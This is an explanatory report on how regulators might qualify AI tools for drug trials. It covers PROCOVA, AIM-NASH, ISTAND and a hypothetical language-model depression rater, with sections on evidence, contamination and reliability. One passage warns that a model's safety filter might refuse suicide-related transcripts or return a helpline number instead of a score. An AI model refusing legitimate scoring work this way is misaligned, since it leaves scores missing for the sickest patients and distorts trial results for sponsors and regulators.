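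Patients in a trial differ in how they would have fared without the drug, and this variation makes the drug's effect harder to see. PROCOVA reduces it in three steps:

1. The sponsor trains a model on data from past patients to predict how someone would do on placebo.
2. Before treatment starts, the sponsor feeds each new patient's baseline data into the model. The forecast is called a prognostic score. The sponsor uses the score's expected accuracy to work out how many patients the trial needs.
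3. When the trial ends, the sponsor fits the equation *outcome = a + b × treatment + c × score*. The number *b* is the estimated effect of the drug.

The reduction in trial size depends on the correlation, *r*, between the forecast and the real outcome. The adjustment multiplies the unexplained variance by about 1 − *r*², and the required number of patients falls in the same proportion. With a correlation of 0.5, a trial would need about 25% fewer patients.

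A bad model does limited harm here. The sponsor assigns patients to the drug or placebo at random and calculates the scores from data collected before treatment, so the forecasts can't systematically favor the drug. If they are useless, *c* comes out near zero and the analysis is roughly what it would have been without them. If the sponsor enrolled fewer patients because it expected good forecasts, the trial could be too small to detect the drug's effect, but bad forecasts would not make approval of a useless drug more likely.

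This is why EMA could qualify the procedure without qualifying a particular model. The opinion covers phase 2 and 3 trials with continuous outcomes, such as a score on a memory test, and sponsors can use their own prognostic model if they fix it in advance. PROCOVA is a form of analysis of covariance, which regulators had accepted for decades. EMA later described AIM-NASH as its first opinion on a method based on AI, so it evidently regarded PROCOVA as a statistical method rather than an AI one.

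### The AI tools in ISTAND

FDA launched ISTAND in 2020. The agency still called it a pilot program in January 2024 but has since dropped the word "pilot" from its announcements. FDA decides whether to accept a letter of intent based on the proposal's scientific merit, the need for the tool, whether the tool is practical and whether there are enough resources to support the work (FDA, 2024). Acceptance does not mean that the tool has been shown to work.

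Deliberate AI's **AI-COA** rates the severity of depression and anxiety. Clinicians usually do this by interviewing the patient and scoring each symptom on the long-established Hamilton scales. AI-COA measures the patient's behavior and some physical signs from audio and video, and a machine-learning model uses these measurements to estimate the Hamilton scores. It was the first AI project and the first neuroscience project in ISTAND.

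FDA took 25 months to accept the letter of intent. In *Qualification of Depression and Anxiety AI-COA through ISTAND* (2026), Marc Aafjes, the company's chief executive, says it submitted the letter on October 30, 2021. On July 29, 2022, FDA issued its memo on whether the letter was complete enough to review, and it accepted the project on November 30, 2023. Even counted from the memo, the review took 16 months, against FDA's target of three.

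Deliberate AI sent its letter a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by early 2026 the company was finishing a trial in which conversational AI agents interview patients. Its ISTAND project remains more modest. Aafjes describes a "hybrid endpoint" that adds the AI's rating to the human rater's, which is meant to make the combined score more reliable. The company plans to replace the human rater at a later stage. This is a sensible way to start, and it follows FDA's advice to begin with a narrow use, but the company could spend years qualifying a version that it already expects to replace.

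**The digital liver model** predicts whether a new drug will injure the liver. It compares the drug's chemical structure with those of older drugs whose risk is known. FDA describes it as the first "in silico" (entirely computational) tool in ISTAND. The proposed use covers only small-molecule drugs, the kind usually taken as pills, before they enter phase 1 trials. Sponsors would weigh the prediction together with their other safety data.

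Liver injury is a leading reason why trials stop early, and FDA says current modeling does not accurately identify the risk in humans, so a model could be useful without being perfect. It would likely have more trouble with drugs that have unusual structures, because it would have few similar drugs to compare them with, and companies would most want a warning about these drugs.

Some AI tools take other routes, such as the biomarker program, which AIM-NASH went through because it measures an existing biomarker. FDA has also posted a letter of intent from HistoIndex, a Singapore company, for qFibrosis, which uses machine learning to measure scarring in unstained liver tissue.

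### How a general-purpose model differs

AIM-NASH, AI-COA and the digital liver model each take one kind of input and produce one kind of result. When AIM-NASH misreads a biopsy, the error is always a wrong score on one of four short scales or a wrongly colored region on the image, so PathAI could count the errors and compare them with a pathologist's. A general-purpose model that read the same biopsy might also add a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or invent a detail about the patient, and kappa would not measure these additions.

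A developer could remove much of this difference by fixing the model's version and instructions, showing it only scanned biopsies, and having software discard all output except four numbers. PathAI's study design would then work with little modification, because comparing scores with an expert consensus does not require knowing how the reader produced them. The regulator could use that design to test how well the general-purpose model performs.

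However, the evidence would cover only this one use. PathAI needed several studies, thousands of biopsies and years of work with two regulators to qualify four scores for one disease and one scanner. A developer that then wanted to use the same general-purpose model to read lung biopsies would have to repeat most of this, so the breadth that makes the model attractive would do little to reduce the validation needed.

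AIM-NASH is also limited to scoring biopsies. With a general-purpose model, the developer has to build in that limit, and someone has to make sure it works.

PROCOVA suggests that a general-purpose model might be easier to qualify for supplying prognostic scores. As long as the sponsor fixed the model in advance and calculated the scores before treatment, randomization would protect the trial's result even if the forecasts were poor. Few other uses have this protection. If a model reads a patient's records and misses a heart condition that should have kept the patient out of the trial, randomization does not prevent the harm.

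## What exactly would be qualified: the model, the system built on it, or the measurement?

A requestor has to name a tool in the letter of intent. If the project uses a general-purpose model, the requestor could name the model itself, such as one version of Claude or GPT. The requestor could also name a configured system, meaning a fixed version of the model together with its instructions, inputs, software and human checks. A third option is to name the measurement, such as a depression severity score, and leave open which software produces it. The choice affects who can apply, who can use the result, and how much anyone can change the tool before it is no longer the one FDA qualified.

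### The model alone

Congress defined qualification in section 507 as a finding that a tool and its proposed context of use can be relied on to have "a specific interpretation and application". A high GLDH level in a boy with muscular dystrophy has such an interpretation because it points to liver injury. A general-purpose model's output has no interpretation until someone knows what the user asked for, so FDA would have nothing to judge. The agency takes a similar view of medical devices. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that FDA says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices cleared.

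A requestor might try to get around this by naming the bare model and attaching a purpose, such as "Model M, for rating depression". Suppose two drug companies then use Model M. One types "rate this patient's depression from 0 to 60". The other pastes in the full definition of every point on a standard scale, with worked examples. The companies could get quite different scores from the same parameters, and a study of one set of instructions would not show how well the other works. Because anyone may use a qualified tool, FDA would be vouching for both sets of instructions, and for whatever instructions the next sponsor wrote.

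The best models may soon be so capable that the wording of their instructions hardly affects the score, and this may already be true for some tasks. But the requestor would have to show it by testing many differently worded instructions, and the finding would then cover instructions like the ones tested. What is qualified would still be a configured system, but its description would allow a range of wordings. A requestor that wants to leave any other component open also has to test the system across the range it wants to allow. PathAI validated AIM-NASH on slides from one scanner, and EMA qualified it for that scanner.

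### The system as a sponsor would use it

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from FDA's device center dated August 18, 2026, asks for comments on how to review devices that use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). According to a passage quoted by Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, FDA would evaluate the final device in the form that users receive, and "not the foundation model standing alone or other isolated subcomponent".

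FDA states that the paper is not guidance, changes no policy, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The paper also concerns devices, so it does not bind the committee that qualifies drug development tools. Its reasoning probably still applies to those tools, because it does not depend on device law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that test results for a foundation model are unlikely to show that a product built on it is competent, because prompting, retrieval, guardrails, workflow and the user interface all affect performance.

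A configured system can have many components. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists the model, its prompts (instructions), retrieval strategies (how the software looks up documents and adds them to the model's input), guardrails (filters that block certain inputs or outputs), orchestration logic (the code that decides which step runs next) and the user interface. The system would stay the same tool only if none of these changed in a way that could alter its results.

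The natural requestor is whoever assembled and tested the system. Section 507 does not require a requestor to own every part, so a university could seek qualification for a system that runs on Google's model. However, the university could tell FDA little about how Google trained the model.

FDA's 2020 guidance also describes how a qualified tool can be changed. The original requestor can propose a modification by submitting a new qualification plan, without a new letter of intent, as long as the context of use stays the same. Anyone else has to begin with a new letter. FDA may then list the modified tool as an additional qualification or merge it with the original. Requestors therefore have a reason to be careful about where they record details such as the model's version. If the version is in the description of the tool, they can propose a newer one through a plan, but if it is in the context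 of use, they have to start again with a letter of intent.

### The measurement, whatever produces it

FDA followed a general rule when it let sponsors choose their own GLDH test. The agency explains in a footnote to the same guidance that qualifying a biomarker does not endorse an "exclusive technology or measurement method", and that another method is acceptable if it has "the same or similar performance characteristics".

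If FDA applied this rule to AI, it could qualify a depression score and let sponsors produce the score with any system that performed well enough. A consortium could apply without owning a model, and sponsors could switch to a better model when one came out. Qualifying the measurement fits the idea of a public tool better than qualifying the model or the system, but it has some difficulties.

FDA wrote the footnote about biomarkers. A depression score is a clinical outcome assessment, so it would benefit from the rule only by analogy.

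A bigger difficulty is that the measurement has to exist apart from the software. GLDH is in the blood whichever machine measures it. A score on an established depression scale is nearly as independent, because trained clinicians produced such scores for decades before language models existed. But if a company's model calculated a new "distress index" from word choice and pauses, the measurement would be inseparable from the system, because another method could be checked only by comparing it with that company's software.

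It's also harder to say what "same or similar" means. Suppose that two systems decide whether patients are depressed enough to enter a trial, and that each disagrees with an expert panel about 10% of patients. The systems are equally accurate, but they could disagree with each other about no patients, if they always make the same errors, or about 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of patients, if their errors are independent. This difference would matter a great deal to a sponsor that changed systems halfway through a trial, and comparing only the systems' accuracy wouldn't reveal it.

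Pathologists were staging fibrosis long before PathAI existed, so regulators could have qualified the measurement without tying it to a particular model, but both FDA and EMA qualified PathAI's software, AIM-NASH. EMA did leave the choice of model open for PROCOVA, where a poor model does limited harm.

| | Bare model | Configured system | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would apply | The model's developer, most likely | Whoever assembled and tested the system | Any group with enough data, such as a consortium |
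| Who could use the result | Any sponsor, with any instructions | Any sponsor that can get the whole system | Any sponsor whose method matches the original one |
| What counts as the same tool | The same version of the model | The same version, instructions, inputs, software and human checks | Any method with the same or similar performance |

The configured system is the realistic starting point for qualification, because it is what the evidence describes. Qualifying the bare model is not workable. Qualifying the measurement makes sense where a score already has a meaning that doesn't depend on the software, but someone still has to build and test the first system.

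### A context of use, written out

The following example is hypothetical. The Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale, common in trials of antidepressants, has ten items, such as reported sadness, reduced sleep and pessimistic thoughts. A clinician interviews the patient and scores each item from 0 to 6, for a total between 0 and 60. Imagine a company that builds a system called Interview Rater on a general-purpose language model. The system reads the transcript of a recorded interview and scores the patient on this scale. (The nearest real project, Deliberate AI's AI-COA, works from audio and video.)

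FDA's template for biomarkers allows 500 characters for the statement itself, and this one would fit:

> Interview Rater 1.0 measures the severity of depressive symptoms from recorded clinical interviews. Sponsors may use it, with review by a trained rater, for a secondary endpoint in phase 2 trials of drugs for major depressive disorder, in adults aged 18 to 64 who speak US English.

The conditions take more room:

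| Element | Condition |
|---|---|
| Model version | One dated release of one named language model, with fixed settings. Web search, memory of earlier conversations and all other tools stay off. |
| Instructions | The scoring instructions in the qualification package, word for word. Sponsors add nothing. |
| Input | The transcript of one interview, which a trained interviewer conducts from a standard guide and a named version of a speech-to-text program transcribes. The model receives no medical records, treatment group or visit number. |
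| Output | Nine whole numbers from 0 to 6, each with a supporting passage from the transcript. The software runs the model five times, keeps the median score for each item and discards all other text. |
| Population | Adults aged 18 to 64 with major depressive disorder and a clinician-rated total of at least 20 at enrollment. The requestor has not studied people with bipolar disorder or psychosis, or interviews in other languages. |
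| Human role | The interviewer scores the tenth item, apparent sadness, which depends on the patient's face and posture. A second trained rater, who does not know the treatment group or the visit, watches the recording and accepts or replaces each of the other nine scores. The sponsor keeps both sets of scores. |
| Missing output | If the system fails to return a valid score for any item, the second rater scores the whole interview. |
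| Outside the context | Primary endpoints, diagnosis, decisions about who enters a trial, monitoring for suicide risk, and the care of individual patients. |

Many of these conditions prevent the model from doing something it otherwise could. A laboratory test for GLDH needs no such conditions, because it can't look up the patient's history or offer a diagnosis.

The model's input should leave out the visit number because patients in a trial tend to improve over time. A human rater who knows that a visit is the last may expect improvement and score accordingly, and a model trained on human writing could show the same bias. The model is run five times because a language model, unlike AIM-NASH, can give different scores for the same input.

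The rule on missing output is easy to overlook. Hall Render notes that a third-party model can bring its own refusal behavior and content policies into a product. People with severe depression often talk about suicide in these interviews, and the model developer's safety filter might block the transcript or return a helpline number instead of a score. Scores would then be missing mainly for the sickest patients, and leaving those patients out could distort the drug's apparent effect.

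The second rater here has more freedom than a pathologist using AIM-NASH, who must accept any of the tool's scores within one point of their own. That freedom brings back some human inconsistency. Keeping both sets of scores lets the sponsor and FDA see whether the rater's changes helped.

FDA might well narrow this proposal. It qualified its first seven clinical outcome assessments only for exploratory use, and a secondary endpoint is more ambitious. The company would probably ask FDA to treat the first two rows of the table as a description of the tool, not as part of the context of use, so that the company could later propose a new model through a qualification plan.

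### A public right to a private model

The right of "any person" to use a qualified tool works well for GLDH, because any competent laboratory can measure the enzyme. The owner of a questionnaire may charge for it, but a sponsor that has paid has a copy and can go on using it. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, nobody else has a copy. The sponsor of a depression trial would have to send the developer each transcript for scoring, and would depend on the developer until the last patient's last visit.

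The right Congress created concerns what FDA will accept from a sponsor. Congress did not require a tool's owner to supply it to anyone, charge a fair price or keep it running. A developer could turn a customer away, ban the rating of patients in its terms of service, or retire the model halfway through a three-year trial, leaving Interview Rater qualified but unusable.

Interview Rater also has two owners. The company that built it owns the instructions and the surrounding software and can promise to license these to everyone, but it can't promise the same for the model, which belongs to the model's developer. FDA lets a requestor transfer its interest in a project to someone else by formal letter, but the letter could not transfer a model the requestor never owned.

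FDA could raise the question of access early. When it decides whether to accept a letter of intent or a plan, it may consider whether the tool is feasible and practical in a trial, and a model is neither feasible nor practical if sponsors can't get it. FDA seems to have less discretion to consider access at the end of the process, because Congress told it to judge the full package on scientific merit. EMA has a clearer rule, which requires that other developers have access to a proprietary method.

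Publication is a further problem. FDA's *ISTAND Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI) Model Content Elements* warns requestors that certain information becomes public once the agency accepts a project. Congress also provided that publication under section 507 counts as a disclosure authorized by law under the Trade Secrets Act, which otherwise forbids federal officials to release companies' confidential information. PathAI could publish much about AIM-NASH without enabling a rival to rebuild its neural networks, but Interview Rater's instructions might be a few pages of text. Anyone with those pages and an account with the same model developer could rebuild most of the system in a day or two. Other sponsors would benefit, but the company that paid for the studies would have little left to sell.

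A requestor could avoid much of the trouble over access by using an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer publishes for anyone to download. If the license allowed it, a consortium could store the exact version, give every sponsor a copy and keep it running for as long as a trial lasted. However, the consortium could not use a closed model, even if one rated interviews better.

FDA could also combine the configured system with the measurement. It would qualify the AI-rated Montgomery–Åsberg score, name Interview Rater as the method that produced the original data, and let sponsors show that other systems match it. Sponsors could then switch to another system if the developer withdrew its model. But each sponsor that switched would have to run a comparison and defend it before a review division, and qualification exists largely to spare sponsors this repetition. That burden would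 be lighter if the requestor kept a set of recorded interviews with expert scores, on which any new system could be tested in the same way.

### A confidential file on the model

Someone also has to tell FDA about the underlying model, and the sponsor often can't. According to RAPS, the trade group BIO told FDA that sponsors commonly use outside vendors' AI models without owning them or having full access to them. BIO asked the agency to find a way to get the information it needs while protecting the vendors' secrets.

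FDA already has a way to do this for ordinary drug ingredients, called a master file. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, gave MedTech Dive the example of a company that makes gel capsules. It may not want to share its ingredients or methods with a drug company that buys the capsules, but FDA needs to know them. The capsule maker can submit the details to FDA in confidence and authorize the drug company to refer to them.

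FDA's drug center has begun to extend this to models. In January 2025 the agency asked for comments on "model master files" to support applications for generic drugs. *Model Master File* (Tsakalozou, 2025), a set of slides by an FDA scientist, lists the contents of such a file: the context of use, the scientific rationale, a report on how the developer built and tested the model, the model and data files, and an index of their versions. In one hypothetical example, four applicants with three different products refer to the same file for a model that predicts whether a protein drug will provoke an immune reaction. They can share the file as long as each product fits the stated context of use. This resembles qualification, but FDA neither approves nor disapproves a master file, and it typically reviews the contents only when an application refers to them.

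It isn't clear whether a model master file could cover a language model. The lawyers Chen, Leiser and Dworkin (2025) note in *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* that FDA's January notice was about generic drugs and did not use the term "artificial intelligence". They thought the files could have an important role in other parts of drug development, but knew of no public statement from FDA about this.

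In its August 2026 paper, the device center went further and asked about a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The model's developer could file it, or a platform provider could, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Hall Render gives the fullest list of what it might contain:

- the model's architecture and where its training data came from
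- supported uses, known limitations and ways in which the model fails
- results on health care tests, including results for subgroups of patients
- safety guardrails
- commitments about updates, and whether audit logs (records of what the model did) are available

A device company could refer to the file with the developer's permission, without seeing its contents. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use. Each device company would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective, with its own configuration, users and setting. If the drug center adopted the same idea, FDA could learn from a file, for example, that Interview Rater's model tended to invent quotations, or that the model's developer promised six months' notice before retiring a version. But only the requestor's own studies could show how well the system rated depression.

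FDA doubts that developers would volunteer information. Innolitics reports that the agency refers in one of its questions to developers' "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A developer would hand over valuable secrets and get no authorization in return, while most of the benefit would go to the companies that build on its model. Medical devices and drug trials are also likely to be a small part of its business. A commitment about updates could oblige the developer to keep running an old version it would rather shut down.

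Innolitics suggests that a file could set a developer apart from its competitors, because its customers would have an easier time with FDA. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a developer could submit a model card, the document that many companies publish with a new model, so some of the work may already be done. A file with little more than a published model card would take almost no effort, but it would give FDA little beyond what is already public. A qualified tool would benefit most from commitments about versions and updates, which developers have the most reason to withhold.

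A confidential master file also fits poorly with section 507. Congress wanted the evidence for a qualified tool to be public, and the section does not mention master files. If a requestor relied on one, other sponsors could not fully read the evidence for the tool they were using. The holder would decide which companies could refer to the file. It could also close the file, and under FDA's definitions no other submission could then refer to it. A sponsor could therefore need the developer's permission both to run the model and to cite the evidence about it.

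## What evidence would show that a general-purpose model is fit for one use?

After naming a configured system and writing its context of use, a requestor has to show that the system works. FDA's qualification guidance sets no standard of evidence, so the best indication of what the agency wants is its general advice on AI in drug applications. FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) describes seven steps meant to establish a model's "credibility", by which FDA means trust in the model's performance in one context of use, built by collecting evidence.

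FDA published the draft in January 2025 and had not finalized it by late August 2026, when Covington still described it as a draft. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that high-level turnover had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. Since the draft, FDA has added only general principles. *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, which it wrote with EMA and published in January 2026, lists ten guiding principles of good AI practice, including a clear context of use and a risk-based approach. These are too general for a requestor to work out from them which studies to run.

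The draft covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It leaves out drug discovery, as well as office work, such as drafting a submission, that doesn't affect patients or study results. If a company used one general-purpose model for both kinds of work, the draft would apply to only some of the output. FDA lists its qualification programs among the places to discuss an AI tool, so a requestor can reasonably use the draft as a guide.

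### The seven steps

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Model risk is the chance that a model's output leads to a wrong decision that does harm. It has two parts. **Model influence** is how much the output contributes to the answer, relative to other evidence. **Decision consequence** is how serious a wrong answer would be. FDA wants sponsors to rate the two separately, and the risk rises with either one. FDA also specifies that the risk is not intrinsic to the model. This suits general-purpose models well, because the same model can be low-risk in one use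 and high-risk in another.

FDA uses two hypothetical examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home instead of staying for observation. Drug B is an injectable drug sold in vials, and its manufacturer wants AI to check how full each vial is. The table also includes Interview Rater, the hypothetical system that scores depression from interview transcripts.

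| | Drug A | Drug B | Interview Rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Who can safely go home after a dose? | Do the vials hold the right volume? | Did the drug relieve depression better than placebo? |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample from each batch | A second rater checks each score, and the primary endpoint comes from elsewhere |
| Model influence | High | Low | Probably moderate |
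| Decision consequence | High | High | Probably moderate |
| Model risk | High | Medium | Probably medium |

The consequence for Drug B is high because a wrongly filled vial could lead to a medication error. Sampling each batch makes the manufacturer rely less on the AI, but the error would be just as serious.

FDA took the main ideas in steps 1 to 3 from ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for judging whether a computer simulation is credible enough for its purpose. Engineers wrote it for physics-based models of medical devices, such as a simulation of the stress on an artificial heart valve. They can check that the software solves its equations correctly (verification) and that the answers match measurements on real valves (validation). A language model that rates depression has no equations for depression, so nearly all the evidence must come from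 comparing its scores with something outside the model. The standard's way of framing a question and rating the risk carries over to AI fairly easily, and most of the difficulties with general-purpose models arise in step 4.

In that step the sponsor describes the model, the data used to develop it, the training and the evaluation. FDA may ask for very little about a low-risk model and for everything on its list about a high-risk one. It sets no pass marks but expects stricter ones for riskier uses.

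If the evidence falls short at step 7, the sponsor can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously, add development data, put controls in place, change the modeling approach, or narrow or abandon the context of use. A sponsor can make these adjustments within its own drug program, but a requestor has to settle them in advance for sponsors it doesn't know. The context of use must therefore specify any supporting evidence, as it did when FDA qualified GLDH only for use alongside the standard liver tests.

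### Training data that the requestor can't describe

FDA asks sponsors who build on a pretrained model to specify the dataset its developer used and how they obtained or developed the model. A company that trained its own risk predictor on 2,000 patients can easily provide this information, but one that rents a closed language model usually can't. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, raised this problem for medical devices when it asked FDA to clarify what it expects when a device uses another company's general-purpose model (CTA, 2025).

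The missing information matters less because a requestor can test the system directly. Reviewers want to know about training data partly because it helps them predict where a model will fail. If the data included few people over 60, for example, reviewers would expect more errors with older patients. A requestor that doesn't know what is in the data can still test the system on older patients, and the result is better evidence than the prediction. The draft asks for each item only "as applicable", so FDA could accept test results in place of the missing information.

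But access to the training data would also let evaluators check whether it contains the test, and more testing does not easily replace that check.

### Tests the model may already have seen

FDA wants test data that are independent of the data used to develop the model, and suggests taking them from a different clinical trial or health care system. That works for a model trained on one hospital's records, but not for a model trained on a large part of the public internet, which may include published cases from the hospital that supplied the test data.

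Contamination, when a model has seen test cases in training, can greatly inflate its score. Suppose a requestor tests a system on 200 published interviews with expert scores, and the model saw 80 of them in training. If it matches the experts on 95% of those 80 and 70% of the rest, the requestor will measure 80% agreement, but sponsors will get 70% on new interviews. Innolitics reports that FDA's device center names contamination as a weakness of public benchmarks, along with saturation (the best systems all score near the top) and unrepresentative cases.

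It is fine if the model was trained on the depression scale itself, because any competent rater has read it too, but the model should not have been trained on the test interviews or their scores. The safest approach is to record new interviews after the developer has finished training the model, keep them private, and get a contract that bars the developer from training on any data the requestor sends to its servers.

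Qualification makes it harder to keep test material private, because section 507 requires FDA to post submissions with their data and evidence. FDA would probably leave out full transcripts to protect patients' confidentiality. Anything it did post, such as sample interviews with an explanation of each score, could end up in the next model's training data, so the requestor could not use it to test a later version.

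Evidence from old trials has a similar weakness. PathAI supported AIM-NASH by rescoring biopsies from finished trials, and AIM-NASH had no information about which drugs had succeeded. A general-purpose model may well have been trained on the published results. If a transcript mentions the drug's name, or even the year and an unusual dosing schedule, those results might influence the model's scores. A requestor that rescored old interviews would have to remove such details first, and could never be quite sure it had removed them all.

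Requestors can also contaminate a test themselves. If a company scores 100 interviews, rewrites the model's instructions, scores them again and stops when the results look good, those 100 interviews have become tuning data. FDA's examples of tuning are choices about a model's architecture and settings, but rewriting instructions has the same effect. The company therefore needs new interviews for the real test.

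### Variable runs and variable wording

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so Interview Rater runs its model five times. FDA suggests repeatability studies to measure this kind of uncertainty.

Averaging repeated runs of the model on the same interview makes its scores more reliable, but only up to a point. Suppose that 70% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between patients, 20% from the interview (the patient had a bad morning, or the interviewer hurried) and 10% from the model's randomness. Averaging five runs cuts the model's contribution from 10 points to 2, so real differences account for 70/92 of the remaining variation, or 76%. More runs could not raise that above 70/90, or 78%, because every run uses the same interview.

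Interview Rater's instructions are fixed, but patients choose their own words. One says "my appetite has gone" and another says "I can't be bothered to cook". To test whether wording alone affects the score, the requestor can reword transcripts without changing their clinical meaning and count how often the scores change. The runs cost little, but a clinician has to confirm that the reworded transcripts keep their original meaning.

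The same method can expose a more worrying bias. Many antidepressants cause side effects such as dry mouth. A model that learned this in training might infer from a patient's remark about a dry mouth that they are taking the drug, and score them as less depressed. Human raters can make the same guess. The requestor can insert the remark into transcripts and see whether the scores fall. If the bias lowered the drug group's average by one point, on a scale where patients' scores have a standard deviation of 10, a drug that doesn't work would appear to have an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Repeated runs would not reveal this, since the model might make the same mistake every time.

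### How many patients better ratings would save

The reason to want an AI rater is that human ratings are noisy, and noise makes a drug's effect harder to see. Reliability measures the noise. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients. In a trial,

observed effect = true effect × √reliability

with both effects in standard deviations. For a trial with two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting the effect and the usual two-sided 5% test, the number of patients needed is

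patients per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (observed effect)² ≈ 15.7 / (observed effect)²

Suppose the true effect of an antidepressant is 0.40 standard deviations.

| Reliability of ratings | Observed effect | Patients per group | Patients in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 164 | 328 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 123 | 246 |
| 1.00 (perfect) | 0.40 | 99 | 198 |

Raising reliability from 0.60 to 0.80 would let a trial enroll 82 fewer patients, a reduction of a quarter, which is a good reason to build Interview Rater. But if it were qualified by mistake, and sponsors relied on the 0.80 figure to enroll 123 patients per group when the system achieved only 0.60 in their trials, their chance of detecting a drug that works would fall from 80% to about 68%. Some effective drugs would fail, and nobody would know that the ratings were the cause.

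The requestor therefore needs a good estimate of reliability. Interviewing each patient twice within a few days, with different interviewers, and comparing the two scores would be better than scoring one transcript twice, which measures only the model's randomness. This estimate would still be rough. With 100 patients and a measured reliability of 0.80, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86, so the trial could need anywhere from 114 to 137 patients per group.

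High reliability also doesn't guarantee that the system measures depression. The formula assumes that errors are random, but an AI rater may make the same errors each time. Suppose Interview Rater partly scores how much a patient talks, which stays fairly constant from one interview to the next. Its scores could have a reliability of 0.80 and still correlate only 0.70 with patients' true severity. If talkativeness has nothing to do with the treatment, the observed effect would then be 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28, and the trial would need 201 patients per group, more than it would need with human raters whose reliability is 0.60 and whose errors are random.

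So the requestor also needs a reference for true severity. The obvious choice is the consensus of several expert raters who watch the same recordings, much as PathAI used a panel of pathologists.

### Rare but serious errors

An average measure such as reliability can be high even when the system occasionally makes a serious error. For Interview Rater, such an error might be scoring pessimistic thoughts as 0 when the patient has described feeling hopeless, or supporting a score with a quotation the patient never said.

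Suppose the requestor checks 300 interviews and finds no serious errors. A system that makes serious errors in 1% of interviews would still have about a 5% chance of making none in 300 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). So the requestor can say, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. In general, after *n* cases without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

Whether a 1% rate is tolerable depends on the use. In a trial with 246 patients and six interviews each, it would mean about 15 seriously wrong interviews, which would probably not invalidate a secondary endpoint if they were spread evenly between the groups. For Drug A in FDA's example, where a serious error sends a patient home with a life-threatening reaction, 1% could be far too high. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

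These figures also assume that the cases are independent and similar to the ones sponsors will have. Three hundred interviews with 50 patients provide less evidence than one interview with each of 300 patients. And if only 30 of the 300 patients speak with a strong regional accent, which might confuse the speech-to-text program, the error rate for that group could still be nearly 10% even if the test finds no errors among them.

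Checking thousands of interviews by hand is expensive, so requestors will want to use another AI model as the checker. The device center seems open to this. According to Innolitics, the center says that adjudicators, whether human experts or language models, should be independent of both the sponsor and the model's developer. Innolitics, which has argued for AI checkers since 2024, suggests having people mark 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and using those to train an AI checker for the rest. This would save money, but the checker can miss the same errors that the rated system makes, especially if both come from the same developer. Human experts would have to recheck a random sample, including interviews in which the checker found nothing wrong.

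### Why the rater and the system need testing together

When a person reviews the model's output, FDA wants the evaluation to cover "the performance of the human-AI team" and not just the model. Human review can add errors as well as remove them. Suppose Interview Rater gets 5% of item scores seriously wrong, and the rater who reviews them catches three in ten of these mistakes, leaving 3.5%. If the rater also replaces 2% of the correct scores with seriously wrong ones, that adds 1.9%, for a total of 5.4%, compared with 5% for the system alone.

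Whether this happens depends on how raters behave when they can see the system's answer. They may shift their own scores toward it, and they may stop looking carefully after a few hundred good scores. As the system improves, its mistakes become rarer and raters get less practice at spotting them. Testing the rater and the system separately would not show these effects.

A suitable study would compare scores on the same recordings from raters alone, the system alone, and raters who see the system's scores. It would use many raters, because a result from one careful person would be weak evidence. It would also include some deliberately wrong system scores late in a long session. The raters should have about as much time per interview as they would in a real trial.

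The requestor might have to return to step 3 after seeing the results. The estimate that Interview Rater has only moderate influence relies partly on the second rater. If the study showed that raters almost never change a score, as happened with the pathologists who used AIM-NASH, the influence would be high, and FDA should want stronger evidence.

### An exam modeled on medical training

FDA's device center is considering a different approach in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. It would assess a device's competency, somewhat as licensing bodies assess doctors. In a passage quoted by Eglovitch, the center explains that regulators have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs, and that a generative AI device may have too many of both for this to be practical. Medical schools have the same difficulty, since nobody can test a student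 on every patient they will meet.

*Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) describes an article by Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard, who want oversight of generative AI to resemble clinicians' training and certification, with supervised practice and regular reassessment. Google sells general-purpose models, so it has an interest in how regulators treat them.

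How much evidence a device needs would depend on two factors. The first is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, which ranges from limited to severe. The second is what the device does, which ranges from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. According to Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to the emergency room with chest pain ranks high.

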